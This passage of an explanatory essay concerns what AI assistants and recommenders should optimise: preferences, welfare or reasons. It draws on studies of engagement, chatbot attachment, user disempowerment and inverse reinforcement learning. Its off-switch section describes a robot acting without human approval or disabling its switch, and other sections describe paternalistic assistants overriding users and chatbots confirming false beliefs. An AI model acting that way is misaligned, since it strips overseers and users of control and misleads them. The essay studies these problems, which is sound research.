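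Two numbers for each option, one for freedom and one for security, can represent Daniel's preferences. Suppose staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, going scores 2 and 8, and going with the bonus scores 2 and 8.1. Suppose also that Daniel prefers one option to another if and only if it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. Then he prefers going with the bonus to going without it, but has no preference between staying and either of them. Philosophers call values like his freedom and security "incommensurable", meaning that no common scale measures both.

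Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do have such gaps in their preferences. They also say that a single number is good enough for some tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip, for example, are generally willing to trade quality against cost, and a reward function can represent that trade-off. A single number causes trouble when an assistant helps one person with everything. If its reward function ranks Daniel's two lives when he doesn't, the assistant may steer him toward one of them for no reason of his own.

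### The standards of a good assistant

Gabriel's last item, values, does not specify which values to use or who should choose them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out that an AI would in practice serve somebody's beliefs about value, and that building in one moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could fairly agree on, such as human rights or those they would choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society.

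Zhi-Xuan and colleagues narrow the task to having each AI system meet the standards of its role, as agreed by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant, they suggest, shouldn't presume to know what the user wants, and should help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better. It should recognize that someone's values can matter more than a passing request. It should also respect other people, so it may refuse to help an angry user hurt somebody.

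Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that training from human feedback already treats raters' choices as evidence about a standard, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Raters are usually asked how helpful, harmless or truthful a response is, not whether they would like it for themselves. This makes it less strange that the raters aren't the users, but raters can still get the standard wrong. If most raters don't notice a certain antisemitic trope, averaging their judgments will teach the system to allow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the judgments of the people a harm would affect most.

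Users' wishes don't settle the standard either. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. The writers who own the copyright would object, and a fair agreement might give them a veto.

Real negotiations among everyone affected will often fail or never take place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that designers can use the standards people would agree to, and that when a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can have its own. The second answer is better, because under the first, someone at the company will have to guess what millions of people would agree to, which is much like guessing what Fred would want.

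### The reasons behind a choice

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions work with a "thick model of value", an explicit record of people's values and how those values support one another. A person's choices alone can't show whether she puts career before relationships out of ambition or because she is giving in to pressure. Asking her to compare more options won't necessarily help, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons. To find out whether she values integrity, for example, an interviewer must already know that integrity involves keeping promises under pressure.

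They also think that writing values down as plain text, as AI companies do in their published principles, is not enough. A system told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, because the instruction doesn't specify how helping relates to learning or honesty.

They describe four ways to be stricter about what counts as a value. A designer could accept only what people consider part of living well, which would exclude wanting to get rich only as a means to something else. She could require that people have actually relied on the value in real situations. She could check that the value is useful to many people in many circumstances, as honesty is. Or she could accept a new value only if it improves on an old one from the person's own point of view, for instance by correcting an oversight.

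Their main example is a method that co-author Oliver Klingefjord developed with others. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflection, they talked about whether she could consult mentors with more experience, or connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers used these judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

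That is encouraging about fairness, but people can think a vote was fair and still think the result was wrong. The figure doesn't measure whether the interviews found what people really valued. A believer might say that obeying scripture was her value, and that the interviewer replaced it with something more acceptable to others. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell the user's own views from suggestions the user accepted. They also describe work on thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

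For individual users, they imagine an assistant that asks someone what she means by "healthy living" before trying to optimize it. She may want to enjoy moving around and care little about her blood tests. The same assistant would ask Daniel what he thinks about when he pictures each life. If he mostly thinks about paying for his father's care, he may want to look for a better-paid job nearby.

### When Daniel insists

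Suppose the assistant tells Daniel about the passports and what happened to earlier recruits. He answers that he has thought about it and still wants the job.

| What the assistant serves | What it does now | Who could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| His informed preferences | Accepts the offer, unless he has missed something else that matters | Daniel, once he knows the facts |
| His welfare | May conclude that refusing would be better for him | Daniel and others, from how his life goes |
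| What he would want after reflection | May refuse if it confidently predicts that he would change his mind | Daniel, but only after he has reflected |
| The standards of a good assistant | Accepts the offer and helps him keep a way out | The people who agreed on the standards |
| The reasons behind his choice | Points out any conflict with what he has said he cares about, then probably accepts | Daniel, by disputing its record of his reasons |

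The main objection to looking past what people say is paternalism. An assistant that thinks it knows Daniel's good better than he does may stop him from living as he chooses. It may be mistaken, and a mistake in its designer's idea of a good life would affect every user at once. His protests may not help, since the assistant can interpret them as further signs of poor judgment. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that tries to infer a user's "true" values without constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto her behavior.

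Yudkowsky accepts the objection where one human being is helping another. People are bad at predicting what a friend would want and too fond of interfering, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He doesn't extend this to an extremely powerful AI. A genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would, in his view, be hardly better than a murderer. He suggests instead that the AI should need much stronger grounds for making something happen than for preventing it. If our distant future selves would adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop us from destroying the ones we have. (Later in the same essay, he demotes this rule to something that people might want in a good society, and is unsure whether the AI should start with it.)

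This rule would protect Daniel from an assistant trying to push him into a new life, but much less from one trying to keep him where he is, because blocking the job counts as prevention.

A better reply, which also applied to Alice's payments to the clinic, is that the choice is Daniel's to make, whether or not it is good for him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make respect for the user's autonomy part of the assistant's role, so their assistant can think Daniel is wrong, tell him so, and still send the acceptance. This answers the objection, but it gives Daniel's preferences two functions. They are evidence about what is good for him, and they are decisions the assistant should respect even when they are poor evidence.

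Serving preferences can be paternalistic too, because any system that infers what people want has to decide when to discount what they say. A video site that promotes whatever people click on may be ignoring their explicit requests to see less of it. When Daniel lacks a relevant fact, the informed version of the satisfaction view replaces his answer with the one he would give if he knew it.

### The case for keeping preferences as the target

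Defenders of preferences can accept much of this criticism. If Daniel has no preference between two lives, a system can represent that with two numbers, as above, and still aim only at what he prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend such representations. The argument about reasons is also weaker than it may seem, because knowing people's reasons helps to predict their preferences whether or not the reasons are the target. A tailor who knows why a customer likes wool will make her a better coat, but he is still trying to make a coat she likes. Russell's broad definition, which covers preferences between whole lives, already includes much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call values.

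Keeping preferences as the target also leaves the designer less to decide. She doesn't have to weigh freedom against security for Daniel or judge which of his reasons should count. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It suggests that one sensible way to help is to let him choose his own toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

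The case is weaker when preferences concern other people. Gabriel notes that some people want to restrict how others live, or want them to suffer. A system that serves a user's preferences needs a reason to leave these out, and that reason can't come from the user's own preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises the same problem for users who aren't malicious, since giving people what they engage with can spread misinformation. Defenders can count everyone's preferences instead, but then they have to decide how much Daniel's wish to leave should count against his father's wish that he stay.

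Preferences are a reasonable target for an app that orders groceries, since shoppers can make the trade-offs themselves and a bad order does little harm to anyone else. A general assistant needs at least the standards of its role to decide when it should do as Daniel says and what it owes his father. But those standards don't tell it whether the job would be good for Daniel. If he asks, it will need some account of welfare, or of his own reasons, to answer honestly. If freedom and security can't be compared, the honest answer may be that neither life is better.

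## Choosing which signals to collect

The designer of Daniel's assistant also has to decide which signals to collect, whichever target she chooses. Suppose Alice watches street food clips on a video app for two hours after dinner and gives most of them a thumbs-up. On Sunday the app asks what she would like to see more of, and she answers "cooking lessons". Three months later she says she wishes she had spent that time differently. Her viewing and ratings suggest the app should show her more street food, her survey answer suggests cooking lessons, and her later judgment suggests the app should not have kept her watching for so long.

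### Clicks and viewing time

Behavior is the easiest signal to collect. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of "engagement", such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Data like these show what holds people's attention among the things they are shown.

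Engagement also partly reflects where the app places each post. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's popular posts page. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, but position made no difference to how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought the posts were. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices, so asking them would not have revealed the effect. A designer can measure it by shuffling the order for a small share of users, and then correct for it.

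Impulse is harder to correct for. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. To study this mistake separately from greed, the paper considers a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only how long they stay.

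The user in their model has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item the user has just watched. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave.

Let $\bar v$ be an item's average value to system 2, and $W$ the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. An item appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

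A session then has two phases. While system 2 still wants more, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item on average, and this lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user gains nothing from the content and loses $W$ per item, but stays until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are therefore

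$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

System 2 can foresee this, so the user never opens the app if the net benefit would be negative. The table uses invented values, with $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Average session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 items | 18 |
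| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 items | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 items | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.92 | User quits | 0 |

The average session lengthens from 5 items to 9 whether the platform makes its content interesting for longer or makes it more moreish. The platform sees the same improvement either way, but the user's benefit nearly doubles in the first case and falls by 40% in the second. If the platform keeps making content more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts. They also prove that, when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user a net benefit of zero.

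Moreish content isn't always bad. In another of the paper's examples, system 2 also enjoys it more, so the user's benefit rises at first and falls only later. Long sessions can also mislead when impulse plays no part, as when someone watches a long series of instructional videos because the app didn't offer the short one that would have answered their question. Engagement is a good guide to benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

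This theory describes how behavior could mislead a platform, but doesn't measure how often it does. It leaves out how habits form. It also assumes that system 2, the planner in us, is right about what we want. Alice's planner might disapprove of an evening of street food that was good for her, but the model doesn't allow for this. On the evidential view, system 2's preferences are probably better evidence about value than system 1's, but they can still be wrong.

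### Noticing the gap from behavior

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out whether impulse is keeping people there. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, its content has probably become more moreish. The platform can also interrupt the feed to suggest a break. People who still want the content will carry on, but people who are only hooked get a chance to leave, so if many people leave right after the interruption, that suggests impulse was keeping them there. Autoplay, by contrast, makes it easier to keep watching. If it raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

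The platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the third row of the table, the user wanted about 5 items and watched 9. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing this difference, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing. Another option is to ask people how satisfied they are after each session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is valuable but hard to stop watching.

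Surveys produce far less data than behavior does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using survey answers to learn which behavioral data the platform can trust, rather than to rank everything.

### What people say they want to see

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking against its users' stated preferences in February 2023. They recruited 806 people in the United States through a crowd-working site and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because the comparison tweets came from accounts participants had chosen to follow, the researchers could separate the effect of the algorithm from that of those choices.

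Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time there, but participants liked its tweets only slightly better overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, so this is a very small difference. They liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and judged the people who wrote them to be much angrier, by 0.75. The algorithm's political selection also made participants feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17.

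That is consistent with the impulse explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone may deliberately reply to an infuriating tweet because they think arguing with opponents is worthwhile, and still say no when a survey asks about "tweets like it".

The study has other limits. It covered only one point in time, and the participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey). Answering questions about roughly twenty tweets in a row is tiring. The algorithm had also influenced whom people followed, so the chronological list wasn't entirely free of its effects.

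A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a larger conflict on the same platform, now called X. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers asked 715 American users about 19 personal values, such as tolerance, and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed reflected their stated values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to go against those values.

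The conflict seems to come mainly from replies. These made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave a similar account. He said the part of the system that predicted replies had been the largest source of posts designed to enrage people, and that favoring replies to friends' posts had cut such posts by an order of magnitude. A designer should therefore test each kind of engagement separately, because a like and an angry reply can mean opposite things.

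### Where considered answers go wrong

Considered answers also leave things out. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was happier, less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side. The timeline showed less hostility toward the reader's own side and about as much toward the other. People may have sincerely wanted these tweets and still ended up less well informed.

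Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds differed from the engagement-based feed more than a random order did, but exposed them to opposing views about as much as the engagement-based feed did. Thirty percent of the interviewees were political independents, which may help explain this. In both studies, people could also choose only from a small pool. The algorithm had picked about half the tweets in the Twitter study, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

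People can also describe the person they would like to be. Alice may ask for cooking lessons that she would never watch. A designer can check by offering her some, seeing whether she watches them, and asking afterwards whether she is glad she did. *Compass* (2026) describes a trial of a tool that let people tell a video feed what they wanted to see more of and what they wanted to avoid. Those who used it spent a larger share of their viewing time on videos they had asked for. That suggests they meant what they said, but the trial had only 15 participants, and their feeds also contained more of those videos.

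### Immediate ratings of a friendly chatbot

Chatbot developers rely heavily on immediate ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses. A rating captures what someone thinks of a response just after reading it. It is more deliberate than a click, but the person gives it before seeing the consequences of the response.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people's ratings for a month to see whether they lasted. They altered Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, with a "steering vector", a list of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model respond with warmth and humor, talk readily about its "feelings" and try to build a relationship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They prepared five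 versions, ranging from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking.

The main study enrolled 2,028 UK adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version, to discussing either personal matters or UK policy, and to a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants talked with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate comparison group of 1,506 people talked with a model in a single session and answered further questions a month later.

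After every conversation in the main study, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. The table shows the average rating for the relationship-seeking versions minus that for the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (no detectable difference) |
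| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (no detectable difference) |

The friendly models' lead in engagingness shrank because people came to find them less engaging and the formal models more engaging, at about the same rate. A developer who used only ratings from first conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold. But the friendly models were still ahead after a month, so collecting the same rating for that long would not have changed the developer's choice. Asking about helpfulness on the first day might have changed it, since participants never found the friendly models more helpful.

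Attachment, by contrast, grew. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week for all versions, and faster for the more relationship-seeking ones. Most of this rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. Meanwhile, participants' sense of being understood fell, and it also fell faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research.

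The researchers also tracked how each person's responses changed over time. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking models added about one such person for every 23 people exposed, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. The 23% is a rough figure because the researchers classified people by the direction of their trends, so it probably includes some who were only a little sad that the study was ending. The differences between randomly assigned groups are more reliable.

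This attachment did not come with better psychosocial health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and social connection). The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a month of friendly conversation probably had very little effect either way. People felt better right after talking to a friendly model, by 2.5 points more than after talking to a formal one, but this benefit also faded. Those who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

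The single-exposure group helps to show which effects take time to appear. One conversation with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later, while four weeks of conversations did. At the end of each study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. In the four-week study, 44% did so, although it took time and they earned nothing for it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-exposure group. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups might explain this. Participants also said goodbye to relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models at similar rates on average.

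The participants earned a fixed wage for short daily conversations, so the trial can't show how much they would have used the AI on their own, or how heavy use affects vulnerable people. But it does show a problem with considered answers as well as immediate ones. If a developer had asked these people after a month whether they wanted an AI companion, those with the friendly models would have been more likely to say yes. On the evidential view, that answer is weak evidence of what is good for them, since the product had increased the wish without measurably improving their health.

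### Approval of conversations that could mislead

People can also approve of advice that misleads them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that someone comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an AI might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on him, tell a user that her boyfriend is "toxic", or write every message she sends him.

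A language model classified the conversations, and the researchers checked a sample against human labels. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

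The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the AI's words or taken over its value judgments. Where users had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average. (In the 1.5 million unrated conversations, they found no cases of users actually taking over the AI's value judgments, so that result rests on the rated data alone.)

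These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The low approval after harmful actions is also less surprising given that the classifier often identified those cases by expressions of regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" after sending an AI-written message. Users who express regret tend to give a thumbs-down.

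A developer who trained directly on these thumbs ratings might well reward misleading replies. Sharma and colleagues tested whether an existing reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, had the same bias. They wrote 360 conversations in which a disempowering reply was likely, such as one where the user asks the AI to confirm a doubtful claim, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had the reward model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets of these. If it favored disempowering replies, it would have picked them more often as the sets grew.

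Their share hardly changed. The reward model didn't favor such replies, as users apparently did, but it didn't counteract that preference either. The conversations were artificial, and the language model that judged the replies sometimes judged apparently equivalent ones differently, so a weak bias could have gone unnoticed.

### Using later regret as a check

Later judgments can reflect consequences that appear only after ratings and surveys are collected. If Alice sends her sister an AI-written message and the two stop speaking, Alice can say afterwards that she should have written it herself. A developer could follow up with a sample of users and treat regret as a sign that their earlier approval was misleading.

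Regret requires a person to notice that something went wrong, so this check fails when they don't. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed continued belief rather than regret. For example, a man who has broken with his family because he wrongly thinks they are part of a conspiracy may be grateful to the assistant that told him he was right.

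Suppose one assistant leads 100 users to send messages that don't reflect their values, and 60 of them later say they regret it. Another leads 100 users into false beliefs, and only 5 later say they regret it. (These numbers are invented.) The second assistant looks twelve times safer when measured by regret, although both misled 100 people. A developer who kept whichever version caused less regret would select for mistakes that users don't discover.

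Regret also goes unrecorded when people don't come back to report it. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when it appeared in the same conversation, so they regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound. Some regret is misplaced, because a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance. Long exposure may also have changed the person judging. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that seven weeks with an algorithmic feed shifted users' political opinions.

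When an assistant has endorsed a factual claim, the developer can have someone check the claim before asking the user to judge the conversation. The user then knows what the check found, which brings their judgment closer to an informed preference. Checking facts won't help much with value judgments. If an assistant persuades Alice that ambition matters more than friendship, there may be no document that shows her she was misled.

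Random assignment can reveal some effects that users don't notice. In the month-long chatbot trial, researchers could compare participants who had talked to a friendly model with those who had talked to a formal one, and see that friendliness hadn't improved their health, whether or not participants noticed. A developer can likewise give a random group of users a different version for some months and compare how both groups are doing. The comparison still depends on what the developer chooses to measure, such as loneliness, sleep or the accuracy of people's beliefs.

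## Inferring the target from the signals

Alice's clicks, her survey answer and her later regret point to different videos, so the designer needs a way to combine these signals. Many researchers treat this as a statistical inference problem. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined in 2000, works backward from someone's behavior to a reward function that would explain it.

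In the Bayesian version, the designer lists the targets a person might have and gives each a prior probability, meaning how likely it is before any evidence comes in. She then models how a person with each target would behave. When the system observes some behavior, it multiplies each target's prior by the model's probability of that behavior given that target, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The assistant in the Alice example reasoned this way when it considered whether she was tempted or had changed her mind.

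### The noisy-choice rule

The model of behavior has to allow for mistakes like the chess player's blunder. The usual way to do this is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c')]}}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person chooses option $c$, and the sum runs over all available options. The expected utility $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the average value the option's outcomes would have if a given hypothesis about the target were true, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is.

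The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 she picks at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. If one of two options is better by 1, she picks it 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 95% of the time when $\beta$ is 3. The rule also makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. With $\beta$ at 1, she picks the better option only 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1, but more than 99% of the time if it is better by 5. (Some papers divide by $\beta$ instead of multiplying, so that a higher number means a less reliable person.)

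The system has to calculate expected utility using the person's own beliefs. If it assumed Richard knew the salsa was contaminated, it would infer from his order that he didn't mind salmonella.

The formula for raters' comparisons in training from human feedback is the same rule with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) can therefore review the alignment of language models as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning.

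### One click and ten clicks

Suppose a video app offers a choice between an outrage video and a lesson. Under the outrage hypothesis, the user values the outrage video at 1 and the lesson at 0. Under the lesson hypothesis, the values are reversed. The hypotheses are equally likely at first, and $\beta$ is 1. The user clicks on the outrage video with probability 0.73 if the outrage hypothesis is true and 0.27 if the lesson hypothesis is true, so one click on it raises the probability of the outrage hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.73. Each click multiplies the odds in favor of that hypothesis by about 2.7, so after ten clicks they are about 22,000 to 1.

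That is far too confident if outrage videos are hard to resist. Suppose the designer adds a temptation worth 2 to the outrage video under both hypotheses. It affects what the user clicks on but isn't part of what she values. If she values outrage, the video has a pull of 3 and the lesson has 0, so she clicks on the video with probability 0.95. If she values the lesson, the video has a pull of 2 and the lesson has 1, so she clicks on the video with probability 0.73. She would probably click on it either way, so the click is only weak evidence that she values outrage.

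| What the user chose | Model without temptation | Model with temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage once | 0.73 for outrage | 0.57 for outrage |
| Outrage ten times | 22,000 to 1 for outrage | 14 to 1 for outrage |
| Outrage seven times, the lesson three times | 55 to 1 for outrage | 29 to 1 for the lesson |

In the last row, the two models lead to opposite conclusions from the same record. With temptation in the model, someone who valued outrage would choose the lesson only about once in 21 tries, so three lessons are strong evidence that the person doesn't value it. Both models also count every click as separate evidence, though ten clicks on one bad evening may provide little more evidence than one.

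A designer who holds the evidential view must also model how a user's preferences relate to what is good for the user. Suppose that people prefer whichever of two videos is better for them 80% of the time (an invented figure), and that each video is equally likely to be the better one at first. Even a million clicks on the outrage video then can't raise the probability that it is better for this user above 80%, because clicks can establish what she prefers but not whether her preference is mistaken. To learn that, the designer needs another kind of evidence, such as how well the user sleeps.

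### When the person knows the system is learning

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this rules out teaching. Explaining the steps of making coffee and showing a robot where the spare coffee is would teach it better than just making coffee efficiently. They also note that a robot that learns someone's reward function shouldn't adopt it as its own. For example, it shouldn't want coffee for itself because the person wants coffee.

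They therefore describe a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the reward it gives. The robot gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it, although nobody has programmed learning or teaching as a goal.

In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was working alone would conclude that she preferred staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot concludes that she hardly cares which she gets and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Someone who clicks on a lesson she won't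 watch so that she will see more lessons later is teaching in the same way.

A robot that fails to notice when a person is teaching it can become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) considers a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Only the person knows which shape they are building, and the person and the robot each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

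Suppose the robot assumes that the person ignores it, and starts with a 20% chance that she wants A. Someone building A would always place her block at the side, and someone building B would do so half the time. A block at the side therefore raises the chance that she wants A only to a third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and also completes B. She can't get A, however rational the robot takes her to be.

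Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person chooses her actions with the robot's interpretation in mind. Someone who wanted B would place her block on top, because nobody building A would do that. The robot therefore infers A from a block at the side. They prove that this method identifies the goal in one step when the person loses nothing by choosing the clearer action. This covers only a narrow class of problems, and they tested the method only on the block task. Other researchers have worried that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people can still steer it more easily than a robot that takes every action at face value.

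### The off-switch game

The same reasoning can give a robot an incentive to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she will allow the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by letting a perfectly rational human decide, and that it does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

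Real people make mistakes. If the human decides correctly 90% of the time, waiting is worth 5, which is still better than acting at once. If she is right only 55% of the time, waiting is worth 1.5, so the robot acts without her. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for it to wait. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for someone who is right more than 95% of the time. Acting without the human is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

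Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain, because it would then be much less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. The game also makes the human's decision the only source of information about the objective. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

In this game the robot treats a press of the switch purely as evidence. Once it thinks it knows better, it has no reason to respect the human's decision the way Daniel's assistant could, unless it has a separate rule for doing so.

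### The designer's own reward as evidence

A designer who writes the objective by hand can also get it wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't mention lava because there was none where she tested the robot, so if it optimizes the reward as written, it may drive through lava.

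Inverse reward design applies the noisy-choice rule to the engineer. Her options are the reward functions she could have written, and the utility of each is how well the resulting behavior would have served her true aims in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so a large penalty for lava would have led to the same behavior as no penalty. The reward function she wrote is therefore no evidence of how she values avoiding lava. The robot stays uncertain, plans for the worst plausible case and drives around the lava.

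In a simulated grid world where 5% of the test squares were lava, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It did so even when the designer had given it no label for lava. All the methods did worse when the robot saw the terrain through a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

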